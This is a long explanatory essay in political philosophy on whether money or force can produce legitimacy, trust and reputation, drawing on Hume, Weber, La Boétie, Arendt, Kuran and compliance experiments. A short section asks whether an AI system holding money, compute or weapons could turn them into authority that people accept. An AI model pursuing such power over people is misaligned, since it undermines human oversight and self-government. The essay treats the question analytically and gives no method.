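# Whether wealth or force can buy legitimacy, trust and reputation

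## What are legitimacy, trust and reputation, and in what sense are they resources?

Legitimacy, trust and reputation are kinds of standing that a person or an institution has in the eyes of other people. An army that captures a central bank can carry off the gold reserve, which keeps its value in a new vault. If the same army captures a courthouse, it gets the building, the files and perhaps the judge, but not the judge's reputation for fairness, because that reputation consists of what the people of the district think about her. Rulers, conquerors and rich men have nonetheless long tried to obtain such standing, mostly with money and soldiers. Using one resource to obtain another in this way is *conversion*. A usurper converts force into authority if his army gets him onto the throne and people then come to regard him as their king. Political thinkers have asked whether wealth or force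 can do this, and how far, since at least the eighteenth century, when David Hume remarked that government rests on opinion only.

### Legitimacy

According to *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, social scientists mainly study why people put up with the power of others, while philosophers mainly study whether they should. The two professions have therefore attached different meanings to the word "legitimacy".

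For social scientists, legitimacy is a belief. The economists Greif and Rubin (2022), in *Political Legitimacy in Historical Political Economy*, define it as the internalised belief that a political authority has the right to govern and to have its demands obeyed. The belief comes in degrees, so some authorities are more legitimate than others. Legitimacy depends on what an authority's subjects believe, so a ruler's own conviction that he has a right to the throne does not add to it.

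*Normative legitimacy* is whether the authority has that right, whatever anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the main theories. John Locke made it depend on consent, within limits that natural law sets on any government. For Joseph Raz, an authority is justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by following their own judgement. Thomas Hobbes made almost no distinction between holding power and holding it rightly. He argued that people who promise obedience to a threatening power authorise a sovereign just as fully as people who set one up by agreement, so long as he protects them. Most other theories distinguish the two sharply. People may revere a king whose title is forged, or throw out a government that is legitimate under a good theory.

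Most social scientists took the belief definition from the sociologist Max Weber, who named three grounds on which people accept authority. They may accept it because it has existed for a long time (tradition), because they have faith in the ruler personally (charisma), or because they trust that the ruler holds office under rules and gives orders within them (legality). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber thought the belief worth studying because he expected it to produce steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit.

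The British political theorist Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on the subject an almost unqualified disaster. His worry was that if legitimacy is only a belief, it begins to look like something the powerful manufacture, and the collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 would then come out as a failure of public relations. He held instead that power is legitimate when it can be *justified* in terms of people's beliefs, and that there are parts of legitimacy which have little to do with belief at all. In his account power is legitimate to the extent that:

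- it conforms to established rules;
- those rules can be justified by beliefs that rulers and ruled share;
- the ruled have shown their consent by some act that counts as consent in their society, such as an oath, a contract or a vote.

His example is the British electoral system. He argued that it was losing legitimacy before the public acknowledged it, because the results had come to match the votes cast less closely while voters' beliefs about elections had not changed.

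The objection is a good one against anyone who thinks propaganda can produce belief at will. It is less damaging to Weber, who did ask what grounds people have for believing, and Beetham admits to some sympathy with that reply. The electoral example also seems to show a belief that was liable to fail more than one that had already failed, since people went on obeying the governments. We can therefore still treat the belief as the thing to explain, and use Beetham's three conditions to explain what sustains it.

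Money or force can also meet some of Beetham's conditions more easily than others. A new ruler can rewrite the law quickly, but a society's shared beliefs about who may rule, and for whose benefit, change much more slowly. Acts of consent lie somewhere in between because, according to Beetham, they bind those who perform them even when the motive is pure self-interest. If a baron swears allegiance to gain an estate, the king can still cite the oath when he deals with the other barons.

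### Trust and reputation

*Trust* is willingness to depend on someone whose conduct one cannot fully check or control. *Trust in the face of uncertainty* argues that someone who trusts knows enough to act but not enough to be certain. A bank that has bolted its safe to the floor and put a camera over it is relying on those safeguards rather than trusting the cleaner.

The political theorist Russell Hardin gave an influential account of trust as "encapsulated interest" in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002; passage reproduced by the records-research project InterPARES Trust). On this account, I trust you when I think you have your own interest in taking my interests seriously, because you want our relationship to continue. My interests are encapsulated in the sense that they have become part of yours. For example, a shopkeeper who wants my custom next year has a reason not to cheat me today,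 and I can see that he has it.

Laurence Becker objects that trust of this calculating kind is just knowledge of another person's incentives, or power over him. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks this too simple and borrows an example from Hardin. If I am holding a gun to your head, my power over you lets me predict what you will do, so I have no need to trust you. You have even less basis for trusting me, since nothing in the situation suggests that your interests are any part of mine.

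Payment may well buy the behaviour that trust would have produced, but it does not give anyone a reason to trust. If a man is offered a thousand pounds to trust a stranger, he has a reason to hand over his car keys, but the offer gives him no reason to think he will see the car again, because a reason to trust somebody has to be about that person.

*Reputation* is what a group believes about someone's character or competence, inferred from past conduct. Even a bad reputation can be useful, for example to an extortionist. Reputation also spreads, so people who have never met a merchant may know whether he pays his debts. It matters for trust because people can trust only on the basis of what they know, a point central to Hardin's account in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (1992), and reputation is a large part of what anyone knows about strangers.

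Legitimacy, trust and reputation are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but a person can have one without the others. Suppose two neighbours quarrel over a boundary wall. The new district judge has only legitimacy. Both neighbours accept that she has the right to decide, but nobody in the district knows anything of her past, and because her predecessor took bribes, they leave as little as they can to her discretion. A property lawyer in the capital has only a reputation, for knowing more about walls than anyone else. He has no right to settle the matter, and neither neighbour would rely on him, because he is said to work for whoever pays most. One neighbour's sister has only her brother's trust. He would let her draw the line wherever she liked without checking it, but she has no authority over anyone, and nobody outside the family has an opinion of her judgement.

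The same distinction applies to governments. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, calls a government trustworthy if it keeps its promises, is relatively fair in making and enforcing decisions, and delivers goods and services. It is legitimate if it can appeal to widely accepted justifications for how it was chosen and for what it does. In her view, trustworthiness may be necessary for people to believe a government is legitimate, but it is not sufficient. A foreign administration might supply water reliably and run honest courts for ten years, and the population might still think foreigners have no right to govern it.

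### Why they count as resources

Calling legitimacy, trust and reputation resources is partly a metaphor, but they resemble money in several respects. For example, they accumulate, so a firm that has paid its suppliers on time for thirty years has a reputation that a firm founded last month lacks. Greif and Rubin treat legitimacy as an endowment that a ruler brings into office alongside his material wealth. The eldest lawful son of a European king had a good deal of legitimacy by birth.

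Legitimacy, trust and reputation can also be used up. A government known for honesty can ask for an unpopular tax and promise that the money will go to flood defences. If the defences are not built, the government loses some of the trust that let it ask. These resources also lower the cost of getting cooperation, since people who think an order is rightful tend to follow it with fewer inspectors and police watching them.

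The comparison with money is weaker when it comes to spending. A ruler has less money after spending it, but his reputation grows when he relies on it to make a promise and then keeps the promise. Legitimacy can also grow through use, although not always to the ruler's advantage. Greif and Rubin describe *legitimating agents*, people or bodies such as a church or a parliament whose recognition makes others believe that a ruler has the right to rule. When a ruler publicly asks such an agent for recognition, for example by having a bishop crown him, he strengthens the agent's power to grant or withhold it later.

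### How they differ from money and weapons

The plainest difference is that legitimacy, trust and reputation exist in other people's minds. The price of gold also depends on what other people think, but not on who holds the gold. A thief can sell a stolen bar for as much as the bank could, once he has melted off the stamp, and a rifle fires for whoever picks it up. A reputation is a belief about one particular person, so no one else can take possession of it.

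In January 2026, for example, the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado gave her Nobel Peace Prize medal to President Donald Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Nobel Prize inseparable from winner but medal can be given away*, the Norwegian Nobel Committee then stated that a laureate may keep, sell or give away the medal, the diploma and the money, but that the honour and recognition stay with the laureate. The Russian journalist Dmitry Muratov is still a laureate although he sold his medal in 2022. Business Today's *Not just Machado* (2026) reports that it sold for $103.5 million, all of which he gave to Unicef's fund for Ukrainian refugee children.

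A new holder of power cannot seize legitimacy, because it depends on what other people believe, but he may still be able to change those beliefs in his favour. He may not even need to change all of them. Greif and Rubin point out that legitimacy can affect people who do not privately share the belief, provided they think most others do, and coronations and military parades are good at creating that impression.

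A second peculiarity is that these resources depend on how their holder got them. Gold weighs the same whether it was bought or inherited, but people treat a good name as evidence of conduct, and it stops being good evidence if it turns out to have been bought. Judges, who control neither armies nor budgets, are alert to this. In 1992, a plurality of United States Supreme Court Justices argued in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* that the Court should stand by its earlier abortion ruling unless circumstances had fundamentally changed, partly because appearing to yield to political pressure would damage its legitimacy. The Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, which shows that later Justices did not find this argument decisive, but not that the worry was unfounded.

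Some evidence suggests that people care less about the origins of authority than they appear to. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Engel (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money by tedious work and were supposed to pay 30 per cent of it in tax. The tax was donated to organisations from a list of ten. The recipient was chosen at random by default, but participants could pay to have their votes influence the choice. They paid more for more influence, and the more influence they had, the more honestly they paid the tax. Most of them also expected, correctly, that the others would vote for recipients they found acceptable themselves, and Engel concludes that they wanted the vote as a way to steer the money rather than out of attachment to fair procedure. If this holds outside the laboratory, a ruler with a dubious title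 could partly make up for it by giving people the results they want. However, paying a small tax to charity is very different from being governed, and Levi's work on actual states suggests that good results alone do not make up for a dubious title.

Finally, these resources can vanish when new information arrives. A newspaper report may shrink a finance minister's reputation overnight, but it won't shrink the country's gold reserve. Engel notes that trust is generally easy to destroy and hard to build. Part of the reason may be that, as Hardin says, people who have had bad experiences trust less and so enter fewer dealings, such as loans, in which they might learn that someone is reliable.

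### The question for AI systems

If an AI system came to control money, computing power or weapons, could it turn them into authority that people accept? Engel asks a related question, whether legitimacy is "technology neutral" when human officials and parties use AI to win elections, make and apply rules, or gather support. People still hold the authority in those cases, whereas here the AI system itself would hold the resources and any authority gained from them.

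Legitimacy requires subjects who believe that the ruler has a right to be obeyed, and they could in principle believe this of a machine. Tradition would be the hardest of Weber's three grounds for an AI system to claim, because no such system has centuries of custom behind it, while a legislature could confer legal office by statute. On Hardin's account, people can trust only a party that has interests and values continuing the relationship. It is disputed whether AI systems have interests, and one that could obtain everything it needed without people would have little reason of Hardin's kind to honour their trust. On the wider definition, trust is willingness to depend on what one cannot fully check, so people can trust an AI system whether or not it has interests, though they may be unwise to do so.

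All these definitions concern what people believe, so they don't settle whether an AI could *deserve* authority. The philosophical theories give different tests for that. Under Raz's, it depends on whether people would act better by following the AI's directives, and under Locke's, on whether they had consented to them.

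## Does all rule rest on opinion?

Hume's remark about opinion is the conclusion of an argument he published in 1741 in *Of the First Principles of Government*. The argument starts from the puzzle of how a few people govern a great many so easily. Its steps are as follows.

1. The governed greatly outnumber the people who govern them, so they are physically stronger.
2. They obey all the same.
3. A weaker party cannot hold down a stronger one by its own strength.
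4. So the governors' own strength cannot be what makes the governed obey.
5. The only thing left that could do it is what people think, which Hume calls opinion.
6. Therefore all government rests on opinion, military despotism included.

Hume argued that even a despot who rules by force depends on the opinion of his soldiers. The sultan of Egypt relied on the mamluks, a caste of slave soldiers, and the Roman emperor on his praetorian guard. Either ruler might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion", since he could hardly overpower them himself.

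Step 5 needs more defence, because fear and greed also seem to be good reasons to obey. Hume accepts that they strengthen a government but denies that they can start one. People hope for favours from a magistrate only if he already has authority or seems likely to get it. A tyrant acting alone could overpower only a few people. People fear him because they expect others to carry out his orders, so his power over them depends on their own opinion or on what Hume calls "the presumed opinion of others".

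Hume distinguishes three kinds of opinion. *Opinion of interest* is the sense that government is generally useful and that the present one is as good as any other that could easily replace it. *Opinion of right to power* is the belief that these particular people are entitled to rule, which is roughly legitimacy as Greif and Rubin define it. Hume thought a government's age produces this belief, since people grow attached to old governments and even to old names. *Opinion of right to property* is the belief that people are entitled to what they own. The seventeenth-century writer James Harrington had made property the foundation of all government, which Hume thought went too far.

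Hume says that where the constitution gives a rich class no share of power, the class may go without it for several ages, because its members have no pretext for claiming authority and the public will not favour usurpers. If the constitution gives the class even a small share, its members can gradually expand it until their power matches their property. His example is the English House of Commons. On this view, rich people can use their wealth to expand authority that the public already recognises much more easily than to create new authority.

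### Withdrawing support

The French jurist Étienne de La Boétie made a bolder version of the argument in *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote in about 1552 while still a student. He points out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so the tyrant's subjects must supply the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them. La Boétie argues that they don't need to fight the tyrant, because he will fall like a colossus without its pedestal if they stop serving him.

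This makes liberation sound too easy. Resolving to serve no more may well free a country within a day if everyone does it, but a peasant who does it alone will probably be hanged. Hume's first step has the same problem, since ten thousand people are stronger than a company of soldiers only if they can act together.

La Boétie did see that more than their subjects' failure of will keeps tyrants in place. Part of his explanation is custom. The first generation submits to force, but he thought their children obey without regret because they have known nothing else. The rest of his explanation is a chain of people who profit from the tyrant's rule. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under the six, and six thousand hold provinces and offices under the six hundred, and the chain continues until very many people stand to lose something if he falls.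 La Boétie calls this chain the secret of domination and dismisses the palace guards as mostly for show.

The chain depends on the private rewards that Hume thought could not found a government. Perhaps both men are right. A captain will serve for next month's pay if he expects the ruler to still be in power then. If he expects the ruler to fall sooner, the promise is worth nothing to him, and a larger promise would not change that.

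In the twentieth century the philosopher Hannah Arendt used the same idea to distinguish power from violence. She defines power as the human ability to act in concert (*On Violence*, quoted in Parietti 2017). Power therefore belongs to a group, and a ruler has it only while the group stays with him. Violence relies on implements such as guns, and one man can use it against many. In a passage republished as *Hannah Arendt on the Relationship Between Violence and Power*, Arendt (1969) argues that an end such as self-defence can justify violence, but that violence can never be legitimate. Power needs no such justification but does need legitimacy, which in her account comes from the group's original act of getting together rather than from anything it does later.

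Some of this is true by definition. If power means acting together by agreement, no one can produce it with a rifle. The empirical claim is that governments that must rely on violence are already in trouble. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence*, Arendt saw violence as a sign that power is declining, because a government with willing citizens has little need to force them. The only exception she allowed was a ruler with perfectly obedient robot soldiers.

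The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a strategy. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he broke a ruler's power down into its sources, which include money, materials, people to carry out orders, their skills, and the ability to punish. He argued that each source depends on people who could withhold it. Subjects seldom have to refuse alone, because they work in ministries, courts, police forces, banks, unions and churches, and the members of an institution can refuse together.

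The Kapp Putsch of 1920 is often used to argue that rule rests on opinion. A brigade of right-wing troops occupied Berlin, the elected government fled, and a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Workers went on general strike, many ministry officials refused his orders, and the central bank refused him money. Kapp held the government buildings but gave up after four days, because too few of the people in them would work for him.

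### Whose opinion?

If Hume's argument works, every ruler needs some people who serve him without being physically forced to. That conclusion matters, but it's much weaker than the claim that governments survive only with the approval of the governed. The sultan could still have driven his subjects like cattle, even if they all loathed him. Hume wrote that a government is secure when opinion of interest prevails among the population at large "or among those who have the force in their hands", and a ruler would usually find the second group easier to satisfy.

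Max Weber seems to have thought much the same about legitimacy. Eyal and Fu (2025) report in *The Work of Legitimacy* that the sociologist Ivan Szelenyi reads him as distinguishing the ruler's staff from the masses. On this reading, the kind of rule depends largely on what officials and soldiers believe about their superiors, whereas ordinary people often obey because they feel helpless. The sociologist Theda Skocpol likewise held that what matters most is the support or acquiescence of powerful and mobilised groups, always including the regime's own cadres.

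The record of how dictators lose power also supports the narrow reading. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report a count by Svolik in which the military was involved in almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski (2022), also drawing on Svolik, reports that only about one-eighth of authoritarian regime breakdowns result from mass protest. He adds that the distinction between revolts from below and splits within the elite may be too sharp, because news of elite conflict brings people onto the streets, and protests in turn create conflict within the elite.

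Even a ruler's own guards need not approve of him. Suppose every member of the palace guard wants the sultan dead, but each believes that the others are loyal and would kill any guard who moved against him. The sultan is then safe because each guard has a mistaken opinion of the others.

### Obeying a ruler whom everyone dislikes

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a simple model of this kind of situation. Each person in a crowd has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be protesting before he will join. Someone with a threshold of 0 will protest alone, and someone with a threshold of 5 waits until five others are protesting.

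Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, where a threshold is the number of protesters a person must see before joining. The person with threshold 0 starts shouting in the square. The person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all ten are protesting.

If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, the first protester still goes out, but nobody joins him because everyone else needs to see at least two people protesting first. He shouts alone until the police take him away. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A pollster who had somehow measured discontent in both towns would have called them the same, even though only the first has a revolution.

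The economist Timur Kuran used such thresholds to explain why revolutions surprise people. His central concept is *preference falsification*, which means misrepresenting one's views in public because of social or political pressure. A man who hates the regime but marches in its parades suffers from having to pretend. If he protests instead, he risks punishment, but the risk falls as more people protest, because the police can't arrest everybody.

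If *D* is the discomfort of pretending and *C(n)* is the punishment he expects when *n* others are protesting, his threshold is the smallest *n* for which *C(n)* is less than *D*. Suppose that *C(0)* is 10, *C(1)* is 6 and *C(2)* is 4. If *D* is 5, he needs two others to join. If a rise in the price of bread increases *D* to 7, he needs only one. This is the difference between the two towns, so a slightly worse harvest could bring down a government that had looked safe for decades.

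Nobody could have reliably predicted the revolution, because people conceal their private views and may not know their own thresholds until the moment arrives. It surprised even the East Germans who made it. Kuran cites a survey by the Allensbach institute, a German polling organisation, which asked East Germans some months after the Berlin Wall fell whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said they had, while 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. Such events tend to look inevitable afterwards, partly because people who once kept quiet are now free to say how much they hated the old regime, and some who did not hate it have good reason to say that they did.

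The model also explains how a regime with hardly any sincere supporters can last for years and then fall within days, as Nicolae Ceaușescu's did in Romania. It does not show that most dictatorships have so little sincere support. Observers can't tell from public behavior whether people privately hate a regime or are content with it, and after one falls it is tempting to conclude that hatred of it must have been widespread.

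### The sceptics

Several political scientists doubt that beliefs about a ruler's right to rule explain much at all.

Przeworski, who grew up in communist Poland, argued in a 1986 essay that a regime's stability depends on whether people have a preferred alternative organised well enough to be a real choice, not on the regime's legitimacy. A Pole in 1975 might have thought that the Communist Party had no right to govern, but there was nobody else to obey. Przeworski also uses this point against threshold models in his 2022 article. Most Poles opposed the regime, he says, but no one believed it could fall, because the Soviet army would not allow it. The number of protesters, whether ten or ten million, did not matter until it became clear that the Soviets could not or would not intervene.

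Przeworski also complains that the whole literature assumes dictators to be unpopular. Some plainly were not, and plenty of people under authoritarian rule give politics little thought. In the Democracy Paradox podcast episode *Adam Przeworski Asks Who Decides What is Democratic*, he imagined a Miss Zhou in Guangdong who has watched her income grow and stays out of politics. It isn't obvious that she believes in the Communist Party's right to rule, or that she secretly wishes to be rid of it. She may have no opinion on the subject. Przeworski once heard a friend ask the dean of economics at the University of Havana, who taught Marx's *Capital*, whether the book was true. She looked blank and answered that it was in the programme, so she taught it.

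*The Irrelevance of Legitimacy* (Marquez, 2015) argues that social scientists would do better to drop the concept of legitimacy and study particular mechanisms, because explanations that appeal to legitimacy conceal several different and often inconsistent accounts of why people obey. Suppose four people pay their taxes. One thinks the government is entitled to the money, another is afraid of an audit, a third wants the schools to stay open, and the fourth pays because all his neighbours do. A researcher who attributes all four payments to legitimacy has not explained why they pay. If the government stopped auditing, the second taxpayer would stop paying at once and the fourth would stop when he noticed that others had, while the first might carry on for years.

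Eyal and Fu make a related charge of circularity against the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that people find an authority legitimate when they experience it as fair. They think this comes close to saying that people find an authority legitimate when they find it legitimate. They add that a belief that is supposed to make rule stable would itself have to be stable, and something else would have to explain its stability.

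The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott attacked the evidence for such beliefs. He lived for two years in a Malaysian rice-growing village, where the poor were polite to rich landowners in person but mocked them in private, worked slowly and stole a little of their rice. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) he called what people say in front of the powerful the "public transcript" and what they say behind their backs the "hidden transcript". Anyone who sees only the public transcript will conclude that the poor accept their place. Both sides have every reason to maintain that impression. La Boétie had already noticed that people show a tyrant's favourites outward respect while fuming inside.

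The political scientist Lisa Wedeen found deference of this kind in Syria, where people acted as if they revered President Hafez al-Assad, the object of an immense personality cult. Gerschewski, in *Legitimacy in Autocracies* (2018), classes people who dislike a regime but act in support of it as opportunists, who don't regard it as legitimate. His scheme partly answers Marquez's complaint by separating what people do from what they believe, but it also implies that observers cannot infer people's beliefs from their actions.

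These sceptics show that a country's being quiet does not prove that its people consent to their rulers. But none of them has refuted Weber, who made most of the same concessions himself. As Eyal and Fu point out, he wrote that people may feign loyalty for gain, or submit because they have no acceptable alternative.

### Opinion about other people's opinions

A good reply to the sceptics is that people may all obey the same person because they believe others think that person's rule is rightful. This combines Hume's phrase about the presumed opinion of others with Greif and Rubin's point that legitimacy can sway people who do not privately share that opinion.

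Suppose a king dies and two cousins claim the throne. The commander of a provincial fort receives orders from both. He has no view on the law of succession and mainly wants to avoid being on the losing side, so he tries to predict whom the other commanders will obey, knowing that they are doing the same. If parliament has recognised the elder cousin and the archbishop has crowned her, he can expect the others to obey her, because the coronation is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. He obeys her, and so do the rest, although perhaps none of them thinks that a crown makes any moral difference.

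In a passage quoted on the blog Roughly Daily, the programmer Vitalik Buterin defines legitimacy as a pattern in which people accept an outcome because each expects everyone else to accept it. This definition suits situations where people mostly want to do what others are doing. It would explain little about a hermit who pays no taxes and wants nothing from anyone.

This reply fits Przeworski's argument, because an organised alternative is one that people expect others to rally to, and a claim of right can help create that expectation. If the army annuls an election, the winner has an advantage over equally popular rivals, because everyone knows that everyone else would regard the winner as the rightful president. Hume's opinion of interest already involves comparing a government with its alternatives, since it includes the belief that no better one could *easily* be settled. Scott's villagers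 do not count against the reply, because people can coordinate on a belief that most of them only pretend to hold. Marquez could also accept it, since it describes one precise mechanism instead of using a single word for several.

Many people may believe that others regard a ruler as rightful even when hardly anyone does. *Authoritarian Elections: A Game-Free Analysis* distinguishes a dictator's real popularity from the consensus about it, and observes that the two may differ dramatically, so that a weak and unpopular dictator can behave like a strong and popular one. His position is fragile, however, because he can lose it once people learn what others think of him, even if nobody changes their own mind.

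A rightful claim to rule is also only one of the things people can coordinate on. The fort commander could instead have decided by which cousin held the capital, or which had paid the largest regiment. A usurper with enough tanks can make it common knowledge that he is winning, and many people will obey him for that reason alone. Whether a rightful claim adds anything then depends on how people behave when the tanks are elsewhere or the winner is in doubt.

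### What happens when people stop cooperating

If Sharp is right, campaigns that withdraw cooperation should bring down rulers fairly often, even without weapons. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested this in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article that they expanded into a book in 2011. They compiled data on 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or expel an occupier. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent.

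The likely reason is that many more people will join a strike than a guerrilla band. Soldiers and officials then have a reason to hesitate, because a large and varied crowd is likely to include their relatives. But the comparison is not an experiment, and organisers may choose peaceful methods where they can already see that the regime is unstable, and take up arms where nothing else seems possible. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for features such as regime type and the gap remained, but they couldn't adjust for everything the organisers knew.

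Nonviolent campaigns have since done much worse. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones. Chenoweth gives several reasons for the decline. Campaigns have become smaller, and their average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. They rely more on street demonstrations, which are easier to organise than strikes but take less away from the ruler. Governments have also studied earlier uprisings and learned to keep their own officials and soldiers loyal.

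So rulers can fall when people stop cooperating, but they can survive a great deal of this if the people they most depend on keep cooperating. In 2011 a large share of Bahrain's citizens joined protests against the monarchy, but it survived. Most of the protesters were Shia, while the king's security forces were overwhelmingly Sunni and included many recruits from abroad. Saudi Arabia also sent troops to support him.

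## What does a ruler gain from being accepted?

Bahrain's monarchy survived the 2011 uprising without the acceptance of much of its population, but it had to put troops on the streets. A ruler whom people accept can govern with fewer troops, and this saving is most of what he gains from acceptance.

People do what a ruler asks because they fear punishment, expect a reward, or feel they ought to. Rewards are expensive because the ruler has to pay everyone who complies, every time. Greif and Rubin point out that fear also costs money, even when everyone obeys and no threat has to be carried out. People have to know that the ruler can punish them and would find it worthwhile, so he has to pay for police, prisons and inspectors whether or not there is anyone to arrest. He doesn't need inspectors for people who pay their taxes because they think they should.

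### The cost of collecting a tax

An example with invented numbers shows how large the saving could be. Suppose 100,000 households each owe a yearly tax of 100 crowns, or 10 million crowns in all. Some pay willingly, and the rest pay only if evading would cost them more. A household caught evading loses 600 crowns. If the chance of an audit is one in five, evasion costs 120 crowns on average, so a reluctant household pays the 100 instead. Each audit costs the ruler 100 crowns, and the tax courts and prison cost a fixed 300,000 a year. The tax office knows from experience which households are reluctant and audits only those.

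| | 90 per cent pay willingly | 40 per cent pay willingly |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant households | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Audits | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Cost of audits | 200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Courts and prison | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Total cost | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Revenue left over | 9,500,000 | 8,500,000 |

Every household pays its tax under either ruler, so the auditors never catch anyone. The resented ruler still spends three times as much as the accepted one to collect the same tax.

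If the tax office could not tell who was reluctant to pay, either ruler would have to audit a fifth of all households, which would leave him 7.7 million crowns. The accepted ruler would do better to close the audit office, the tax courts and the prison. He would lose the tenth of his revenue that people pay only from fear, and keep 9 million. The resented ruler would keep only 4 million if he did the same, so he would have to keep auditing.

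### Quasi-voluntary compliance

An accepted ruler would still be unwise to stop auditing taxpayers, because people who pay willingly this year may not do so next year. Levi calls compliance *quasi-voluntary* when the law requires it but people comply out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. Their willingness depends on the government keeping its promises and acting fairly, as Levi expects of any trustworthy government, and on evidence that it can and will punish free-riders, who use the roads but leave others to pay for them.

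A shopkeeper who pays his taxes in full while three of his neighbours openly pay nothing will begin to feel like a fool. So the ruler who closed the audit office might collect 9 million crowns in the first year and much less in the third. Greif and Rubin treat punishment and legitimacy as substitutes, so a ruler with more of one needs less of the other. That is right for the reluctant households, but Levi's account implies that a little punishment of other people helps keep the willing ones willing.

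Levi uses a separate term, *contingent consent*, for cases where a government asks people to volunteer, for example for military service. Here acceptance brings the ruler willing effort that he might not get through even the most severe threats. He can force a man into uniform, but it is much harder to force the man to show initiative when his sergeant isn't watching.

### When the regime is in danger

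According to Greif and Rubin, legitimacy matters most when a regime faces a threat to its existence, such as an invasion, because people then worry less about future punishments. In the tax example, suppose an enemy army has crossed the border and taxpayers think the government has only an even chance of lasting long enough to collect its fines. Evasion now costs 60 crowns on average instead of 120, and the reluctant households stop paying. The accepted ruler's revenue falls from 10 million crowns to 9 million, while the resented ruler's falls to 4 million just when he most needs to pay soldiers. He could deter evasion again by auditing more than a third of the reluctant households instead of a fifth, but he would have to hire the extra auditors during a war, when they too would wonder whether he would last long enough to pay them.

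Some willing payers are more dependable than others in such a crisis. Greif and Rubin describe people who obey from an inner sense of duty, which does not depend on future rewards or punishments. Levi's taxpayers pay partly because they expect the ruler to keep his side of the bargain. A ruler who may soon lose power cannot promise them much, so he can probably count on people who obey from duty for longer.

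### The Chicago surveys

All this assumes that people obey an authority more willingly when they accept it. The best-known evidence is in Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). His interviewers telephoned 1,575 residents of Chicago in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. They asked people how often they broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, how likely they thought they were to be caught, and how far they felt obliged to obey. People's sense of right and wrong predicted their behaviour best. Their view of the authorities' legitimacy predicted it too, and the fear of getting caught mattered much less. People who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly also tended to regard those authorities as more legitimate.

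Tyler et al. (2015) later used research of this kind to argue for policing that relies on willing cooperation. They objected that surveillance and sanctions had cost a lot of public money and had mixed effects.

The main critics are the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep. They accept that people who find the police fair tend to find them legitimate, and that people who find them legitimate tend to obey the law, but they deny that anyone has shown either link is causal. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, they reviewed the studies published since their first essay on the subject in 2017 and still found no evidence of causation.

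The pattern could arise even if accepting authority did not make people more obedient. If a woman's parents taught her to respect the police, that upbringing may explain why she drives carefully, feels obliged to obey, and remembers a traffic stop as courteous. A man who steals cars will meet the police often and may come to resent them, in which case his disobedience explains his opinion. Tyler's second round of interviews let him compare people's earlier views with their later behaviour, which helps a little but cannot rule out upbringing. He also relied on people's own reports of their offences, and those who revere the law may be the least willing to admit to shoplifting.

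### Rules and enforcers that people choose

Experimenters can get around this problem by deciding at random who gets an accepted authority. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) did this in *Institutions and Behavior* with 276 students at Brown University. The students played a game for money in groups of four, and each played against one other member of the group in each round. Two players who cooperated got 50 points each, and two who defected got 40 each. A player who defected against a cooperator got 60 and left the other with 10. A player therefore did better by defecting whatever the other did, and cooperation fell from 32 per cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the tenth.

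The students then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48. Under the fine, a player does better by cooperating only if he is at least about 94 per cent sure that the other will cooperate, since cooperating gains him 2 points if the other cooperates and loses him 30 if the other defects. In some randomly chosen groups, the computer ignored the votes and decided by chance whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether their votes had counted.

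In the next round, 72 per cent of students cooperated when their own group had voted for the fine, and 50 per cent when the computer imposed the same fine. Some of that gap could come from differences between people who vote for fines and people who don't, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared students who had voted the same way. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated when the vote imposed it and 58 per cent when the computer did. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41 and 42 per cent. Being outvoted did not make the minority more willing to cooperate at first, but they did cooperate more for a few later rounds, partly because they kept meeting people who cooperated.

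The effect may not extend to every kind of rule. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, in *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed it in the 2010 data with a different statistical method, but found none in a new experiment where participants worked at a task and nobody's earnings depended on anyone else's effort. Perhaps a vote matters mainly where people have to rely on one another, as taxpayers do if Levi is right, and less for someone like a clerk who fills in forms alone.

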